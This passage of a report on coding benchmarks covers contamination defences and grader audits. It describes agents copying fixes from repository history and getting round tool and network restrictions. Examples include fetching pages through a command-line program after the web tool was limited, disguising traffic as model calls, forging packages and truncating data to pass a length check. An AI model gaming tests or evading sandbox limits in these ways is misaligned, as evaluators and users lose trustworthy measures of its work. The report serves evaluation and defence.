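| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Pro | History and network | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | History and network | Under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | History and network | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | History and network | 4.3 |
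| GPT-5.5 (highest effort tested) | SWE-bench Multilingual | History and network | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Multilingual | History only | 8.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | History only | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | SWE-bench Multilingual | History only | 2.0 |

The last three rows come from Zheng and colleagues, and the others from Jain. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code and runs one itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but this result is unfavorable to its own model.

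Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a loss of about 103 tasks. It had retrieved the fix on about 400 of the tasks it solved, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those without retrieving the fix. The model in Dan and colleagues' test solved about two thirds of such tasks without it.

Opus 4.6 seems to have needed the fixes even less. Datacurve traced a quarter of its passes to copying, yet it lost less than a point in Jain's test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also tested it with the history sealed and GitHub blocked. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives its score as 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The scaffolds differed, but a model that depended on copied fixes should have done worse.

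Look-ups can therefore exaggerate how much one model improves on the last. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points when both routes were open and by 6.0 points when both were closed.

Part of each drop may have a cause other than losing access to the fix. Closing the network also blocks documentation, and Jain's team removed earlier history as well as later, although developers often consult old changes to understand a project. This could explain part of the 3.4 points that GPT-5.5 lost. The history-only test by Zheng and colleagues isolates the effect of later commits better, because their standard set-up already blocks the web and they removed only those commits. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards. But each model ran only once per condition, so a small drop like Qwen's two points (six tasks) could be due to chance.

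### Four defences and their limits

Removing later history closes the first route completely if the testers do it for every project and every copy of the images. SWE-rebench, Epoch AI and Zheng and colleagues keep the history from before the task, which an ordinary developer would have. CAIS and Cursor give the agent a repository with a single commit and restore the full history only for grading. Using a single commit leaves less room for mistakes but also removes earlier history that the agent could legitimately use.

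Removing the repository's later history doesn't stop an agent from finding the fix online. While running SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues found that Claude Code had copied a fix from that history. After they deleted it, the agent used its web tool to read the original discussion on GitHub. When they restricted the tool, the agent fetched the same material with an ordinary command-line program.

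The surest way to keep the fix from the agent is to block every connection except the one to the model, as V2 does. V2 also disables web tools that run on the model company's servers, since these could fetch a page without using the test environment's connection. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model, but the block still stopped it.

Weaker network restrictions are more practical. CAIS blocks only GitHub's addresses, but a blocklist is unlikely to cover every copy of the fixes that the AgentSeal audit found elsewhere. CAIS warns that its countermeasures may be incomplete and that other people's images may lack them. Cursor allows access only to a list of package registries, so agents can still install software. Jain calls this a best-effort control.

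Closing the network can also break a task, because some projects download packages while their tests run. V2 therefore reopens the network for grading, which 32 tasks need.

V2 deals with the third problem by grading in a fresh container. It saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a new copy of the task's environment and runs the tests there, so anything the agent altered outside the patch is discarded. If the verdict differs from the one in the agent's own container, the team grades the patch twice more in fresh containers and takes the majority of the three fresh-container results.

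This check caught some agents faking packages they could not download. Gemini did so on three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling each forged a package version. All of these attempts passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one. The effect on scores was small, since three tasks are less than half a point on V2. When Dan and colleagues compared three open-weight models in three scaffolds, they graded the runs only in the containers the agents had used, so that comparison lacked this protection.

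A fresh container does not protect against a forgery in the patch itself, such as an imitation of a missing library, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches for signs of fake packages and the logs for downloads or changes to stored packages.

Log review can catch routes to the fix that nobody thought to close, but only after a run, so testers must decide what to do with runs in which a model cheated. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs the Senior SWE-Bench benchmark, at first dropped the 12 tasks out of 100 on which any of the top models had successfully cheated. It now runs each model three times per task and excludes only the runs with cheating, which reduces the loss to five tasks but takes tens of thousands of long runs. The newer rule may also inflate some models' scores. If a model looks for the answer mainly when it is stuck, excluding those runs mostly removes attempts that were going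 badly.

### What the main benchmarks do

| Set-up | Later history | Network while the agent works | Where grading happens | Review of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Removed | Model only | Fresh container | Yes |
| Epoch AI on SWE-bench Verified | Removed | None | The modified code; no fresh container mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SWE-rebench | Removed | Available for installing packages | Not mentioned | Yes |
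| SWE-bench-Live | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Separate container | Not mentioned |

Epoch AI and Dan and colleagues both keep the agent from finding the fix through the network or the repository's later history. Epoch AI gives the agent's container no network access and deletes all history from after the original issue. One typical reason it leaves out a task is that the tests need the network, whereas V2 keeps such tasks by restoring network access for the grader.

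The main difference is in the grading. Epoch AI describes running the tests "on the modified codebase" and does not mention moving the patch to a fresh container. If the tests run in the agent's container, a change outside the project's code could affect the result. No evidence shows that this has happened in Epoch AI's runs, and the few cases in V2 suggest that it would rarely change a score by much.

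The main gap in SWE-rebench is network access. The standard prompt on its website tells agents to install any missing packages, which normally requires a connection. Badertdinov and colleagues rely on reviewing the runs afterwards and are working on further controls. The benchmark's contamination flag depends only on dates, so it cannot detect an agent that finds a recent fix online.

Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live has the opposite combination. Under its instructions, testers collect the agent's changes as a patch and grade them separately in the task's image, so changes elsewhere in the agent's container don't count. But the instructions include no step for removing later history or limiting the network. Two labs could follow them and get different scores because only one blocked network access.

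### Fixes that the model remembers

None of these measures stops a model from recalling a fix it saw in training, as the models OpenAI questioned about SWE-bench Verified did. Log review is unlikely to help either, because an agent that writes a patch from memory makes no suspicious requests, and its run can look like that of an agent that quickly understood the bug. The 73.0% that Opus 4.8 scored with both routes closed may therefore still include fixes it remembered.

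## Benchmarks whose tasks and graders are written from scratch

Some benchmark developers no longer use merged pull requests and instead ask engineers to invent changes that the projects have never made. Because no fix has been published, a model cannot have memorized one and an agent cannot look one up. The engineers also write the tests. Unlike developers who write tests for a pull request, they know the tests will be run on solutions they have not seen, so they can limit the tests to behaviour that every correct solution must share.

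Datacurve released DeepSWE, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI called for benchmarks built by experienced developers. It had said in February that it was building its own new evaluations.

### How DeepSWE works

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects, written in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Most projects supply only one task, so knowing a particular project well helps very little. Datacurve builds training data for coding models, and Shi, one of its engineers, describes how it gets the tasks:

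1. Engineers compete for bounties on a Datacurve platform called Shipped. Many are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write tasks for. A project needs more than 500 stars on GitHub and active development, and experts check that people really use it.
2. The author writes a task description, a reference solution and hidden tests. Nobody submits the solution to the project.
3. The agent works on the task in a container without internet access. Every model uses the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent.
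4. The grader runs the hidden tests. Each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. According to Epoch AI, running out of time or context counts as a failure.

DeepSWE's task descriptions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of SWE-bench Pro's, while its reference solutions average 668 added lines, more than five times as many as SWE-bench Pro's. DeepSWE also mostly lets the agent decide which functions to create and where to put them, unlike SWE-bench Pro, though Shi concedes that some descriptions still hint at an approach.

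A task description can leave out the names of internal functions if the tests check only behaviour. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes a request to let users of ABS, a small scripting language, add a step to a slice, as in `value[start:end:step]`. The tests use ABS code such as `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`, so the agent can name the functions inside the interpreter however it likes. The pylint test in SWE-bench, by contrast, failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. Testing behaviour is easiest when users already have a way to reach the feature, as they do in a programming language. If a task adds a new public function, the description still has to name it.

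### Scores at launch and since

GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE at launch with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. VentureBeat reported that scores spanned 70 points, compared with about 30 on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, which VentureBeat took as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tasks had inflated some mid-tier models' scores. That may be true, but a weaker model would also struggle with DeepSWE's much larger changes and shorter instructions even if it had memorised nothing.

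With 113 tasks, each of the top three scores has a 95% interval of plus or minus 8 or 9 points. GPT-5.5's 14-point lead is probably real, but the two-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is too small to show which is better.

Shi says that in about two thirds of the Claude runs Datacurve examined, the model dropped part of a multi-part request. For example, when asked to support both synchronous and asynchronous calls to a hook, it might write only the synchronous version. GPT models were the least likely to miss a requirement.

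*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes how Datacurve revised the set-up in June 2026 but kept the tasks. The first version left later commits visible in the repository, so an agent could have found a solution there if the project had since added a similar feature. Datacurve searched the projects and found no such case up to 5 June. Version 1.1 deletes the later history anyway and grades the agent's committed patch in a fresh container. It also records every test by name, so an agent can't pass by making some tests disappear. Datacurve also fixed tasks whose software packages had changed since launch and removed tests that failed at random.

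A score from the first version is a poor baseline for measuring later progress. Datacurve describes the old and new scores as close, and the average change across the ten configurations it ran on both versions was 3.3 points. However, GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, far more than the two-point margin Datacurve gives for Gemini's new score.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 74.1% on Datacurve's leaderboard and Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8%, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026). AI companies report higher scores from their own runs, including 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full and 77.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The top models no longer show the wide spread in scores that had distinguished DeepSWE. In October, Pigott's team found four models within 0.9 points of each other. The team's scores for Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are about two points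 lower than the September ones, so the difference between sources is larger than the gap between the models.

### Audits of DeepSWE's graders

Datacurve checked DeepSWE with the same language-model judge it had used against SWE-bench Pro. The judge disagreed with DeepSWE's grader on 1.4% of attempts. Most of these disagreements (1.1% of attempts) were over patches that the grader failed but the judge considered correct. The write-up of Shi's talk notes that Datacurve's technical report calls this a rate of disagreement. This differs from an error rate because the judge and the tests agree when both miss the same fault.

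Days after the launch, June Kim ran a much simpler check, applying each reference solution to see whether it passed its own tests (Kim, 2026, *Auditing DeepSWE*). All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a Docker component that the grader needs. After Kim installed it, 109 passed. The other four, from tasks based on LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub, failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

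Kim does not identify the cause. The tasks could be broken, the tests could fail at random, or the software in the environment could have changed after the benchmark was finished. Even if all four tasks were impossible, an agent could still score 96.5%, so the effect on the rankings is small. Nobody seems to have caught the problem before release, which is more worrying, since the whole check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

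Datacurve doesn't appear to have replied to Kim directly. Version 1.1 came out two weeks later with fixes for changed packages and unreliable tests, two of the three possible causes Kim gave. The announcement doesn't list the repaired tasks, so it is unclear whether the four reference solutions now pass.

Kim's check finds graders that reject a correct solution, but graders that accept wrong ones seem to be the bigger problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 106 DeepSWE tasks and found that in 36 of them the reference patch still got full marks with one block of its changes removed. Some removed blocks may not have affected anything the description asks for, so this doesn't prove that a third of the graders are faulty. But it fits with the TestJack audit, which rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE patches that had passed.

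In the ABS task, one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the statement `a[::-1] = a` should reverse a list, turning `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 2, 1]`. One agent's patch copies the values one at a time into the same list it is reading from, so it overwrites the 3 before copying it and produces `[1, 2, 1]`. The official tests can't catch this bug because they only assign values from a separate list.

A reviewer might forgive that mistake, but the other example is harder to excuse. In a task from wazero, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a test checks that one compressed snapshot is smaller than another. An agent made the first one smaller by cutting off the end of its data, and said so in a code comment. The result is no longer a valid compressed file, but the test checks only its length.

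If Datacurve's 1.1% is roughly right, writing tests from scratch can avoid most overly strict ones, but the tests can still leave much of the behaviour unchecked. A feature of several hundred lines has more behaviour to cover than a seven-line bug fix.

### What maintainers reject

Even a complete set of tests would check only what the code does. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows their conventions. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how much these concerns matter on SWE-bench Verified.

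METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and explained why.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68%. To adjust for disagreement among maintainers, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure. A model whose patches they would merge on 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

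After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 points lower than they did under the automated grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Agents may still be able to write acceptable code despite this result. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

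The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true value of the 68% figure could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. METR also found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence because the trend depends on which models are included. The study covers three Python projects, and its newest model dates from 2025.

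### How ExpertCrowd-SWE grades with rubrics

ExpertCrowd-SWE, which the freelance network Toptal released in November 2026, contains 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 languages. The median description is only 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The people who wrote the tasks also wrote the rubrics for grading them. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, which lets a grader give partial credit and check more than a pass/fail test does.

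Task authors first write a draft that gives the project's exact version, the request and a grading plan. They may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public. AI tools may help set up the environment, but the idea and the solution must be the author's own. Once a reviewer approves the draft, the author builds the task and runs Claude Opus 5 on it five times. A senior engineer then checks everything, including the trial runs.

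Pigott's team wanted graders to ask what a maintainer would ask, which is whether to merge the change. The weights in each rubric add up to 1, and a typical task has ten criteria. Most are tests that use the software's public interface. There are also two kinds of stricter rule:

- A blocker is a criterion that the solution must meet. If it fails, the score cannot exceed a cap set for that task, for example 0.60.
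- A gate is a condition with no weight of its own, such as leaving the project's existing tests unchanged. If it fails, the score is zero.

A run that fails a blocker scores min(Σ*wᵢcᵢ*, *κ*), where *cᵢ* are the criterion scores, *wᵢ* their weights and *κ* a cap. If the cap is 0.60, a patch that meets criteria worth 0.85 scores 0.60, while one that meets criteria worth 0.45 still scores 0.45. Blockers lowered the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and gates set another 80 to zero.

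Kim's check is part of the build process here. A task's environment builds only if the reference solution gets full marks on every criterion, and both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment get zero. Some tasks have further trial patches. In 30 tasks, the grader must reject an attempt to cheat. In 35, it must accept a valid solution that differs from the reference, but the other 65 have no direct check of this kind.

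Language models judge criteria in only ten tasks, which carry 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight, so even a judge that was always wrong could hardly change the overall scores. The team kept this share low because of concerns about bias and reliability. It has not yet reported how often the judge agrees with people, and it lists an independent audit of the graders as future work.

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit in all five runs |
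|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 0 |

Without partial credit, the bottom four models would all score between 1% and 4%, because they almost never finish a task completely. Opus 5.5, Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek, which score within a point of each other on DeepSWE, are almost 35 points apart here, partly because Pigott's team chose the final tasks to be difficult for current models.

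The order of the top two is uncertain. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 3.6 points, which the team says could be due to chance. The team also excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, which DeepSWE would count as failures. Opus 5.5 had 27 such runs and Astra had none. If those 27 runs had scored zero, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, level with Astra. That is the worst case, since the runs would probably have earned some partial credit.

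### The cost of writing tasks by hand

FrontierCode may have taken more work to build than any other benchmark of this kind. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, introduced it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. An automated pipeline like SWE-rebench's can produce thousands of tasks and replace them when they become too old, which would be impractical at 40 hours per task.

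Small task sets also make scores less precise. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, a different set of 100 tasks could change a model's score by 3 to 6 points either way. The margins on the DeepSWE and SWE-rebench leaderboards don't include this error. The choice of tasks can also be narrow in other ways. Shi says that DeepSWE has too few tasks that involve refactoring or tracking down a bug, both of which take up much of a developer's time.

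Rubrics reflect their author's taste. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would see the same text, but the patch fails because the maintainer's rubric requires the whole warning to go through the new function.

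Lu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a later change to the function would affect only the first line. That is a good reason to ask for a revision, but the task description never mentions longer warnings, and a developer who lost all credit for this could fairly call the test too strict. Another maintainer might have accepted the code. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged, and maintainers who reviewed documentation for *DoGBench* (2026) had different priorities.

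FrontierCode tries to catch bad grading rules before they are used for scoring. Task writers must try to get a lazy or dishonest solution past their own rubric, and then write a valid solution that differs from the reference. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores differ as they should. Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but its announcement applies the figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

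At launch, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero, so these scores don't distinguish broken code from working code that the maintainer would send back.

FrontierCode relies on language models far more than ExpertCrowd-SWE does. It uses them to grade code quality and, for some tasks, to rewrite the hidden tests to fit the names and error messages in the agent's solution. Rewriting the tests would have solved the `get_annotation` problem, but a model's mistake could turn a good test into one that accepts a wrong solution.

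The reliability of such judges depends on the information they have. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), a judge with detailed acceptance criteria, the relevant parts of the code and a checklist agreed with experts on 95.2% of 750 points, while an agent that searched the repository on its own agreed on 78.0%. Comparing a judge with experts is a better test than repeating its judgements, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same answers five times and reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria.

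Finally, once an original task is published, later models may be trained on it. DeepSWE's public dataset includes the hidden tests and reference solutions, as its page on Harbor shows. The agent can't see them during a run, but a company collecting training data can. DeepSWE's protection against memorised fixes is therefore strongest for models trained before May 2026, and most of the current leaders were released later. There is no evidence that they were trained on the solutions, but it is hard to rule out.

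Toptal published 24 of its tasks and kept 76 private, while Cognition has no plans to release any. But some FrontierCode tasks come from chains of earlier pull requests, so parts of their solutions may already be public. As with SWE-bench Pro's commercial set, outsiders can't check the private tasks, even with Kim's one-dollar test.
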